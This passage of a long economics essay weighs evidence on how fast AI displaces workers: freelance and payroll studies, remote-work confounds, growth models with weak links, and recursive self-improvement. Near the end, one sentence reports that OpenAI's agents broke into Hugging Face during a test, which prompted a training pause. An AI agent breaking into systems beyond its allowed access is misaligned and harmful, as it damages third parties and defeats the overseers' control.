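The freelancers do best when AI can complete a quarter of the tasks. Qiao and colleagues call this level the inflection point, but it is the peak of a curve that falls slowly at first. Each freelancer loses half a job as AI's share of the tasks rises from 25% to 50%, and two and a half jobs as it rises from 75% to 100%. Freelancers would hardly notice passing the peak, and most of their losses would come well after it.

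Employment in Bessen's cotton mills also rose before it fell, but it fell because customers eventually had enough cloth. The freelancers' customers still want the work but no longer need a person to do it. The model leaves out new kinds of work and keeps the number of freelancers fixed, although higher profits would normally attract more of them. It also can't predict when any occupation will reach the threshold, as Qiao and colleagues acknowledge.

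### Translators and web developers

Qiao and colleagues tested the idea on a large freelance platform, using monthly work records from May 2022 to October 2023. They left out November and December 2022, the months around ChatGPT's release on 30 November. They compared freelancers in each field with similar freelancers in construction design, where ChatGPT was of little use.

After the release, translators accepted 9% fewer jobs than the comparison group and earned about 30% less, while web developers accepted 6% more jobs and earned about 66% more. The translators' loss of work came quickly but was modest. They were already accepting 7% fewer jobs in January 2023, and the gap had grown to about 12% by October. Experienced translators lost about 14% of their jobs, compared with 4% for the others. Clients may have started to care less about experience, or the experienced translators may have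 expected demand to fall and left.

Three of the thirteen fields studied lost work: translation, business writing, and language tutoring and interpreting. Clients filled about 24% fewer business-writing jobs in total.

The gains in the other ten fields are harder to believe. Photographers' earnings rose by 177% relative to construction designers', and a text chatbot seems unlikely to have caused that. All thirteen comparisons use construction designers as the baseline, so if they had a bad 2023, every other field would look better than it was. The earnings percentages are also shaky. Translators accepted no job in about four out of five of their monthly records, and because zero has no logarithm, estimates of this kind depend on how researchers treat those months. The translators' loss of jobs is more convincing, because a bad year for construction designers would have hidden part of it.

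OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 provided a second test. If the model is right, better AI can switch a field from gaining work to losing it, but not back. Four fields seemed to switch to losing work after GPT-4: information security, financial planning, online community management and contract law. But the statistical evidence for a loss was weak in the first two, and the estimated loss in the other two was indistinguishable from zero. All four still had more work than before ChatGPT. No field switched from losing work to gaining it, but only the three that had already lost work could have.

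The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a smaller effect on another platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. It also cites research in which demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

Clients can stop hiring a freelancer overnight, so a sudden collapse should appear in freelance work before ordinary jobs. By late 2023, freelance translators had lost a noticeable amount of work, but their market had not collapsed. AI has improved a great deal since then, so evidence from 2023 is a poor guide to how translators are doing in 2026.

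### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records provide more recent evidence, and they cover employees. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups according to how much of the work a language model could take on. These are the changes in employment between November 2022 and June 2026:

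| Workers | Change |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | +6% |
| Everyone in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as their peers' employment in other occupations. Older workers in the exposed occupations had no comparable gap.

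Firms made the change by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The rate at which young workers left jobs exposed to AI fell, and pay barely changed. The Victorian boot trade and the stock of farm horses also shrank mainly through a lack of newcomers.

The change has been steady. Fortune (2026) reported that the gap had grown by roughly half a percentage point a month, which is close to the average implied by 19% over 43 months. The number of young workers in exposed occupations fell by about 3% a year, similar to the rate at which the number of American steelworkers fell between 1958 and 2011. But the total may lag behind employers' decisions. Someone hired at 22 stays in this age group for up to four years, so a sharp drop in hiring in the spring of 2026 would hardly have affected the June figure.

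The best evidence that AI is responsible comes from records of how people use Claude. Anthropic classifies conversations by whether people hand a task over to Claude or work on it with Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where handing over was common, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly worked with Claude, especially for experienced workers. A general slump in office work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms or adjust for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates.

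Other results weaken the case. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. This could mean that something other than AI hurt educated workers, or that AI is best at the knowledge people learn at college. The exposed occupations also boomed in the pandemic and began declining relative to other occupations before ChatGPT existed. By November 2022 they were back at their earlier relative position, but they then fell about 17 points below it.

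The biggest problem with the payroll data is that the Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration. The evidence for a large gap in white-collar industries is therefore fairly good, but the 19% may not apply to the whole economy.

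### Is remote work to blame?

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that other researchers have blamed AI for harm that remote work did to beginners' job prospects. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners they rarely see, so firms that went remote have a reason to hire experienced people instead. The jobs people can do from home are largely the same office jobs AI can help with. Rankings of occupations by exposure to AI and by exposure to remote work have a correlation of 0.77, so a study that measures only AI exposure may pick up the effect of remote work.

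Lambert and Schindler assembled records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. According to Fortune (2026), the share of new hires going to early-career workers had fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries. When they considered AI and remote work separately, the two seemed to explain the fall about equally well. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to an undetectable level. They estimate that by 2025 about one in twenty new hires for financial analyst jobs had shifted from junior to senior, relative to hires for carpentry jobs, which can't be done from home.

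The timing of the decline also fits their explanation. David Deming, who helped measure the turnover of American occupations since 1880, notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) adds that the New York Fed found firms less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young workers.

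Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. Adjusting for remote work narrowed their gap only from 18 points to 15. They also found a gap in jobs that people mostly can't do from home, such as receptionist and bank teller. The two teams may disagree because one used payrolls and the other online CVs, or because one defined juniors by age and the other by the level of the post.

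Remote work spread in a single burst during the pandemic, so it explains a decline that began in 2022 better than a gap that was still widening in June 2026, though firms may take years to change whom they hire. Remote work and AI may both be contributing, and AI's effect may be growing. Good Morning America reports that the Stanford team conceded in a February follow-up that AI's effects might have begun as late as 2024. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects of AI on employment, since they studied only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

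### The graduates of 2026

If AI had suddenly made it hard for beginners to get jobs, people who graduated from college in the summer of 2026 should have had more trouble finding work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the US government's monthly household survey to check for a jump in their unemployment in June, July and August. Fairlie and Wu thought 2026 might be the first year in which workplaces used AI widely enough for its effects to show.

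They found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates. The rate was not unusually high for the summer months, and it had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Reporter.gr, a Greek news site, gives the rate as 7.3% for graduates aged 22 to 25, higher than the previous summer but within the normal range. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points, but that broader rate had not risen significantly either. Unemployment was somewhat more closely related to whether people could do an occupation remotely, which gives Lambert and Schindler some support.

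According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), employers surveyed in the autumn planned to hire 2.4% fewer graduates from the class of 2026, but by spring they planned to hire 5.6% more.

None of this contradicts the payroll records, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed. *The Capability Transfer* cites New York Fed figures for the second quarter of 2026 of 5.6% unemployment and 42% underemployment (working in a job that doesn't usually need a degree) among recent graduates. Household surveys also reach few people of any one age in any one occupation, so they could miss a gap confined to a few white-collar fields. But they would probably have shown a sudden collapse in graduate hiring across the economy.

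The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that unemployment had risen over three years among young people without degrees as well as among young graduates, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. It concludes that AI is probably not the cause of the weakening job market. This is a good argument against blaming AI for the whole decline, but AI could still be making a general slowdown worse for graduates.

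The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States in which AI had no discernible effect on overall employment.

### How quickly are people handing work to AI?

AI use has spread much more slowly in the wider economy than among Jones's colleagues. In September 2023, 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports a more recent rise from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, AI use would take about 12 years to rise from 10% of firms to 90% on Fisher and Pry's substitution curve.

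If we measure from 2023, the same rise would take only about six years, but the earlier figure may come from a differently worded question. Either estimate could also be badly wrong if adoption doesn't follow the curve. A firm can report using AI when only a few of its employees use it occasionally, so the share of work that AI does could be far lower than the share of firms using it, or could rise much faster.

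Anthropic's own research has changed much faster. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from below 1% in February. If the share followed Fisher and Pry's curve, it would go from 10% to 90% in about seven months.

This is a second sudden change in use at the company where Jones works, and it involves much broader work than answering questions. It is also weaker evidence. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading the work, and a small change in the definition of leading could change the total a lot. Researchers still supervise the work Claude leads, and the measure doesn't show how many researchers the company would have hired without Claude.

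Using AI more doesn't always produce much more finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. An employer who counted releases rather than lines of code would see a much smaller gain in productivity and have less reason to cut staff.

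### From a sudden change in a task to a slow change in jobs

AI's ability has changed suddenly on some tests, and so has its use at one company that makes AI. No study cited here has found a sudden change in employment across a whole occupation. Translators' work fell quickly but modestly, while young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI changed more, over more than three years.

An example shows how a swing as fast as Jones's could leave so little trace. Suppose a team of 25 spends a tenth of its time answering questions, and AI takes over 80% of that work in six months. This frees 8% of the team's hours, equal to two full-time jobs. If five people leave each year for ordinary reasons, the manager can make the whole saving in less than five months by not replacing the next two. Nobody loses a job, and the only people affected are the two, probably young, who would have been hired if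 the posts had been advertised.

If AI took over 80% of all the team's work in the same six months, and the team had nothing new to do, the firm would need only five people. Two or three of the other twenty would leave anyway, and the rest would lose their jobs within the year.

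## Can past automation be projected onto AI?

Earlier machines took decades to change employment across a whole economy, even when they replaced the operators at a single telephone exchange in minutes. Anyone who expects AI to be equally slow has to assume that it is the same kind of machine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) make that assumption for part of their analysis, treating AI as perhaps the next phase of an automation that began with steam power. They write that this lets economists use history to think about AI, which is a good reason to try the assumption but not evidence that it is true.

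One of those economists, Charles Jones of Stanford, has since made a detailed attempt to project past automation onto AI, with his colleague Christopher Tonetti. (He is not the Andy Jones who wrote "Horses".)

### How much growth came from automation?

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) divides production into tasks that either people or machines can do. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the switch itself adds nothing to output. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the person would have.

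This is the premise of "Horses", that machines improve while people stay roughly where they are, applied to the whole of American private business from 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti split the growth of productivity (the part of growth that more workers and more equipment don't explain) into two parts:

productivity growth = b + k × g

Here b is growth from people getting better at their tasks and from all other causes, k is the share of income that goes to machine owners, and g is how much faster machines improve than people. The estimates are −0.1% a year for b, 0.35 for k and 3.6 percentage points a year for g, which together give the 1.2% annual growth in the official statistics.

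Machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. Jones and Tonetti calculate that at least 87% of the productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if firms had been unable to automate anything new after that year. In a February talk they put the figure at around half, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

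The case for projection is quite strong. Machines took over most of the tasks people did in 1950 and improved faster than people throughout, while average incomes kept growing at about 2% a year.

The weakest part of the work is the count of automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how many of them machines did in each decade, a step they call "heroic". If machines had taken over tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum for g would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. So the finding that machines improve much faster than people depends heavily on a language model's guesses about details such as how far shops had automated their work by 1957.

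### What is a weak link?

Jones and Tonetti assume that output depends on every task, and that doing more of one task makes up poorly for doing too little of another. In symbols,

Y = (Y_1^((σ−1)/σ) + Y_2^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output, Y_1 and Y_2 are the amounts of each task done, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below 1, even an infinite amount of one task leaves total output finite. The scarcest tasks are the weak links that hold everything else back.

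This elasticity differs from the one between tractors and horses, which measured how easily farmers could swap one way of doing a task for another. Jones and Tonetti let a machine replace a person completely within a task, but they rule out making up for undone work on one task, such as ploughing, with extra work on another, such as bookkeeping.

The formula is easiest to follow when σ is one half, because it then becomes

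1/Y = 1/Y_1 + 1/Y_2 + …

which works like adding up time. Suppose a programmer spends a third of the week writing code and the rest working out what customers want and testing the result. If AI writes the code instantly, a week's work takes two-thirds of a week, and output rises by half. In general, making a share s of the economy infinitely productive multiplies output by 1/(1−s). For other values of σ the multiplier is

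(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Share of the economy made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (half of everything people are paid to do) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Perfect, unlimited software would thus make Americans at most about 2% richer, unless σ is well above one half. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, output would rise by less than a fifth even if infinitely productive machines took over all the work people do at computers.

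The last row of the table shows how much depends on σ, which nobody has measured for AI. Jones and Tonetti offer two pieces of evidence that it is low. First, computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it. Second, economists' estimates of the elasticity between equipment and labour mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and σ should be lower still. But this evidence comes from decades when computers could not do most office work, so it can't show how much the remaining tasks will limit output once AI can do much of that work.

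### The simulated future

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add a loop. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for research that produces more ideas. They run the simulation with machines across the economy improving as they have in private business since 1950, and again with machines improving everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry. These are the results in the paper's draft of March 2026:

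| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Share of people's remaining tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Economic growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

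Infinite income is impossible, so the result only means that growth speeds up until the model breaks down. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) gives newer figures from May, in which growth in the computer version reaches 13% by 2040. Jones considers the two versions extremes and expects AI's effects to be very large but to take thirty years rather than five. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) stresses that this forecast already allows for very rapid progress in AI itself.

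Each version also has three possible endings. In one, machines eventually do everything and their owners receive all income. In another, 3% of tasks always need people, and the workers who do them end up with nearly all income, because everything else has become so cheap. In the third, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the private-business version, growth is almost identical in all three for about 75 years. Growth statistics could therefore look normal for decades, and workers could not tell from them which ending was coming.

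The loop has a tipping point in the strict sense. Jones and Tonetti summarise its strength in a single number, Φ, which is roughly

Φ = (yearly improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth rate of the economy

Growth accelerates without limit if Φ is above 1 and eventually settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1. Φ is about 0.95 in the private-business version and about 2 in the computer version, so the predicted outcome depends on which industry's history is projected.

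Even the private-business result is fragile. In slides from January, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5 instead of 0.3 and got a Φ of 1.40, which means runaway growth. The forecasts for the next few decades changed much less. In January they had output 19% above trend in 2060, and in March 13%. Passing the tipping point also doesn't make the change fast. A rough formula for the time until growth becomes infinite is

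1 / ((Φ − 1) × current growth from the loop) = 1 / (0.40 × 0.014) ≈ 178 years

### Which assumptions make the forecast slow?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, calls the accounting of past growth very reasonable but doubts that the simulation will change the minds of people who expect rapid change. In the model, every new idea improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, firms would aim their research at the task that holds up production, because improving it is worth the most. Tractor makers did much the same with the farm horse's remaining tasks, though it took them about 25 years.

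Coey's other objections concern what is special about AI. The model has only one general stock of ideas, so AI can't speed up AI research in particular. It also takes the difficulty of finding new ideas from decades when people did all the research. And it lets the workforce grow by only 1% a year, while AI that works like an employee could multiply as fast as investors pay for it. Coey proposes adding these "digital workers" to the model, with a stock D that changes each year by

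change in D = investment in AI − δ × D

where δ is the share that wears out. A human workforce growing at 1% a year is about 10% larger after ten years. If digital workers doubled every year, there would be about a thousand for each one at the start. Coey admits that suggesting changes is much easier than building a model with them in it, so nobody knows yet how much each would speed up the forecast.

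The blog Bayesian Investor accepts the model but disputes its inputs. Its author expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 and thinks the model would produce roughly that if Charles Jones assumed that robots could do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030. The remaining weak links, in the author's view, would be things like energy supply rather than human labour. The author attributes the slow forecast almost entirely to the low elasticity, which a later draft apparently lowers to 0.2, rather than to the pace of automation.

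The formula for Φ suggests that both the automation rate and σ matter. Raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 4% a year roughly doubles Φ, while raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases it by about a third. But the blog is right that σ stops protecting workers when machines can do the scarce tasks too. The remaining disagreement is about when that will happen. Jones and Tonetti expect people to spend several more decades calming patients with dementia, rewiring old buildings and running kindergartens. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outdo people by 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, based partly on METR's time horizon. Applying that measure to these jobs is a large extrapolation, because it covers mostly software tasks.

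### Can weak links make a collapse more sudden?

Weak links are good for workers as long as people do the scarce tasks. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a fixed share of the remaining tasks every year, so people's share of tasks falls towards zero. Workers still receive about two-thirds of all income, because machine-made goods become so cheap that they account for only a third of spending.

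Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how this protection can fail. If machines become able to do every task within 20 years, wages in their simulation rise slightly at first, then collapse before full automation. If this takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, machines take over a large group of tasks quickly and the rest slowly. Wages collapse but later recover, because a long tail of tasks still needs people.

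The two results are compatible. Aghion and colleagues note that workers keep their share only if automation isn't too fast compared with investment. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race in which automation lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks, while new machines raise wages by making everything except human work more plentiful.

The model of Aghion and colleagues is simple enough to show the race in numbers. When σ is one half, output depends on the number of machines K, the number of workers L and the share of tasks b that machines can do:

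1/Y = b²/K + (1 − b)²/L

Suppose there are nine machines for every worker, and each machine does exactly as much as a worker at any task it can do. The wage equals the output one more worker would add.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 |

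If automation advanced at a steady pace, with machines able to do another 5% of tasks each year, wages would rise for 14 years and lose the whole gain in the next four. Wages would rise at first because people would be doing the scarce work, then fall because too little of that work would be left to keep workers scarce. Once machines could do 90% of tasks, workers would compete with them at the same tasks and earn only what a machine would.

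With 99 machines per worker, wages would peak at about 30 times their starting level when machines could do 90% of the tasks, and fall back to that starting level when they could do 99%. More investment therefore delays the fall and makes it steeper. The example leaves out investment after the peak and improvements in the machines, either of which could soften or reverse the fall. But it shows that rising wages during partial automation are poor evidence that wages will keep rising. Slow automation doesn't guarantee higher wages either. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes an economy in which machines take over the last human tasks ever more slowly, and growth explodes while wages stagnate in the long run.

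Something similar can happen inside a single job when one bad step ruins the result. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Economists call this kind of work O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, find that firms may then automate many tasks at once, even though the machines improve smoothly. To see why, suppose a job has ten steps, and the finished work is worth $100 if every step is right and nothing otherwise. A person makes no mistakes and costs $4 a step. A machine is free but sometimes gets a step wrong. The table shows what the employer gains on average:

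| Machine's accuracy at each step | Person does all ten steps | Machine does one step | Machine does five steps | Machine does all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $60 | $54 | $39 | $35 |
| 94% | $60 | $58 | $53 | $54 |
| 95.5% | $60 | $59.50 | $59.40 | $63.10 |
| 97% | $60 | $61 | $66 | $74 |

Just above 95% accuracy, the employer's best choice switches from using the machine for none of the steps to using it for all of them. Each extra machine step saves the same $4 but does less damage than the one before, because the work is already more likely to fail.

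This example leaves out an effect that favours workers. In Gans and Goldfarb's full model, people can spend the time they save on the steps they still do, and do them better, so automating part of a job can raise a worker's pay. They conclude that measures of exposure to AI, which add up the tasks a machine could do, overstate how many workers will lose their jobs, because the effect on workers depends on which tasks still hold up the work.

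Handing work back and forth between people and AI also takes effort. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models firms that let AI run several neighbouring steps without a person in between. A firm may then give AI a step in which a person has a comparative advantage, because AI already does the steps before and after it. In this model too, smooth improvements in AI can produce uneven gains.

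Charles Jones contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only one of their tasks. A driver's job is much closer to a single task, so Jones expects self-driving cars to lower drivers' pay.

### Will slow adoption give people time?

All these models assume that firms choose quickly and well. Charles Jones points out that electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy. Factory owners had to rearrange production before they got the full benefit of electric motors. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because people, firms and institutions change slowly however fast the technology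 improves.

AI could spread faster than electric motors did, since many firms can use it through computers they already own. In Peterka's model of substitution, making new capacity ten times cheaper shortens a 22-year takeover to about two years. But buying capacity was only part of the problem for factories. Even with cheaper software, someone still has to decide which records an AI system may see, who checks its work and who is liable for its mistakes.

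Slow adoption gives workers more time on average, but it can also make the eventual change more abrupt. The writer Gwern argues in *‘tech economics’ directory* that companies are so used to building everything around human workers that they leave new technology unused for years, until a crisis forces them to reorganise. The spread of remote work fits this pattern, since video calls had existed for years before the pandemic closed offices. A deep recession might similarly push firms to suddenly adopt AI systems they had been ignoring.

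### What could make AI different?

The most important proposed difference between AI and past automation is breadth. A loom could only weave, so people who lost work to it could move to other tasks, including new ones. If AI can also do most new tasks, reinstatement weakens. For example, if machines had been able to do 80% of the new work in Victorian bootmaking, the English industry would have had roughly 97,000 workers in 1911 instead of 213,000.

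Nobody has shown that AI can do new work this easily. On text tasks, AI's success rates were fairly similar across fields, as expected of a general technology. But in late 2025, AI still failed at nearly all the larger freelance projects that researchers gave it, and physical work is a separate problem. Engineers took decades to develop general-purpose tractors, so the range of work AI can do may also grow gradually.

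AI is also easy to copy. A farmer who wanted another horse had to wait for a foal to grow up, and a hospital that wants another radiologist has to wait years for one to train. A developer that has trained an AI system to do a job can run as many copies as its computers allow. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforces of the leading AI companies will grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands.

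These numbers probably overstate how much useful work gets done, because copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the more AI agents a company assigns to a problem, the more of their effort is wasted or repeated. Copies also need computers and electricity. Easy copying is a strong reason to expect AI to take over a job quickly once it can do it, but it doesn't make AI able to do the job any sooner.

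The remaining difference is that AI can help to develop better AI, as Good predicted. Of the three differences, only this one could create a tipping point in the strict sense. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by two economists who co-wrote a paper on the subject, warns that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. If AI makes researchers twice as fast, progress may settle at a new, faster rate, because a runaway requires each improvement to produce a larger one.

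Whether this happens depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the stock of ideas Q grows at the rate

growth of Q = q × R^λ × Q^(φ−1)

where R is research effort, q is a constant, λ shows how well extra effort pays off, and φ shows how past ideas affect the search for new ones. They set λ at 1 and φ at −2, so the growth rate is proportional to R/Q³. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, research effort has to increase eightfold just to keep ideas growing at the same rate. AI research would run away at these values only if doubling the stock of ideas increased the research that AI could do by more than eightfold. The values describe research across the whole economy, however, and ideas about AI may be easier or harder to find.

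*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the effects of one field of research on another. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Weak links don't prevent this as long as automation advances fast enough. Automating all software research is a demanding condition, since Anthropic estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development, under human supervision.

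Public data don't yet show runaway AI progress. Claude's estimated share of that work grew rapidly during 2026, while the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at much the same pace as it had since 2024. But research takes months to affect a released model, so a recent speed-up in research could still be missing from the scores. The index also has arbitrary units, which makes a modest acceleration hard to detect.

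If there is no runaway, developers still control much of the pace. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It reported in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September, it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

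These pauses were short. Two weeks is about a ninth of the four months that METR's time horizon has recently taken to double. The companies could also resume when they chose, and a pause at one company leaves its competitors free to continue. Still, extending the trend means assuming that companies will keep choosing to train models at the same rate, which two leading companies briefly chose not to do in 2026.

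### Horses, chess players or bootmakers?

A forecast from history depends on which part of history one picks:

| Comparison | What decided the outcome | What it suggests for workers |
|---|---|---|
| Horses off the farm | A motor vehicle could do their one main task | Most of the work gone in 15 years |
| Horses on farms | Machines learned their tasks one after another | Growing numbers, then a fall over four decades |
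| Chess professionals | People pay to watch people | Machines far ahead, but the job survives |
| Past human occupations | Machines did some tasks, and people did the new ones | Slow national decline, with sudden local losses |

The history of human occupations shouldn't settle how general AI would affect people, even though it offers a larger sample than the single case of horses. It includes hundreds of occupations, most of which didn't collapse quickly, and the workers were people, who unlike horses can retrain, vote and own shares. But in nearly all these cases, the machines were narrow and left people plenty of other work. A hundred more such cases would provide little evidence about a general machine.

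A better reason to prefer one comparison is that the same causes operate in the case of AI. For any job, researchers can check whether machines can do all its tasks or only some, whether they also do the new tasks that appear, whether they need a person to run them, and whether customers want a person or just the result. If people fill most of the jobs that AI creates, and pay rises in occupations where AI does part of the work, the history of human occupations is the better guide for now. If AI takes over new tasks as quickly as old ones and needs less supervision each year, the history of horses becomes more relevant, even if total employment remains high.

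The answers also differ from job to job, so one comparison doesn't have to cover the whole economy. A taxi driver is like the delivery horse, while a radiologist is more like the farm horse of the 1920s, which farmers still needed for work tractors couldn't do. So radiologists have more reason to watch how well AI does the rest of their job, such as advising other doctors and deciding which scan a patient needs, than how well it reads scans.
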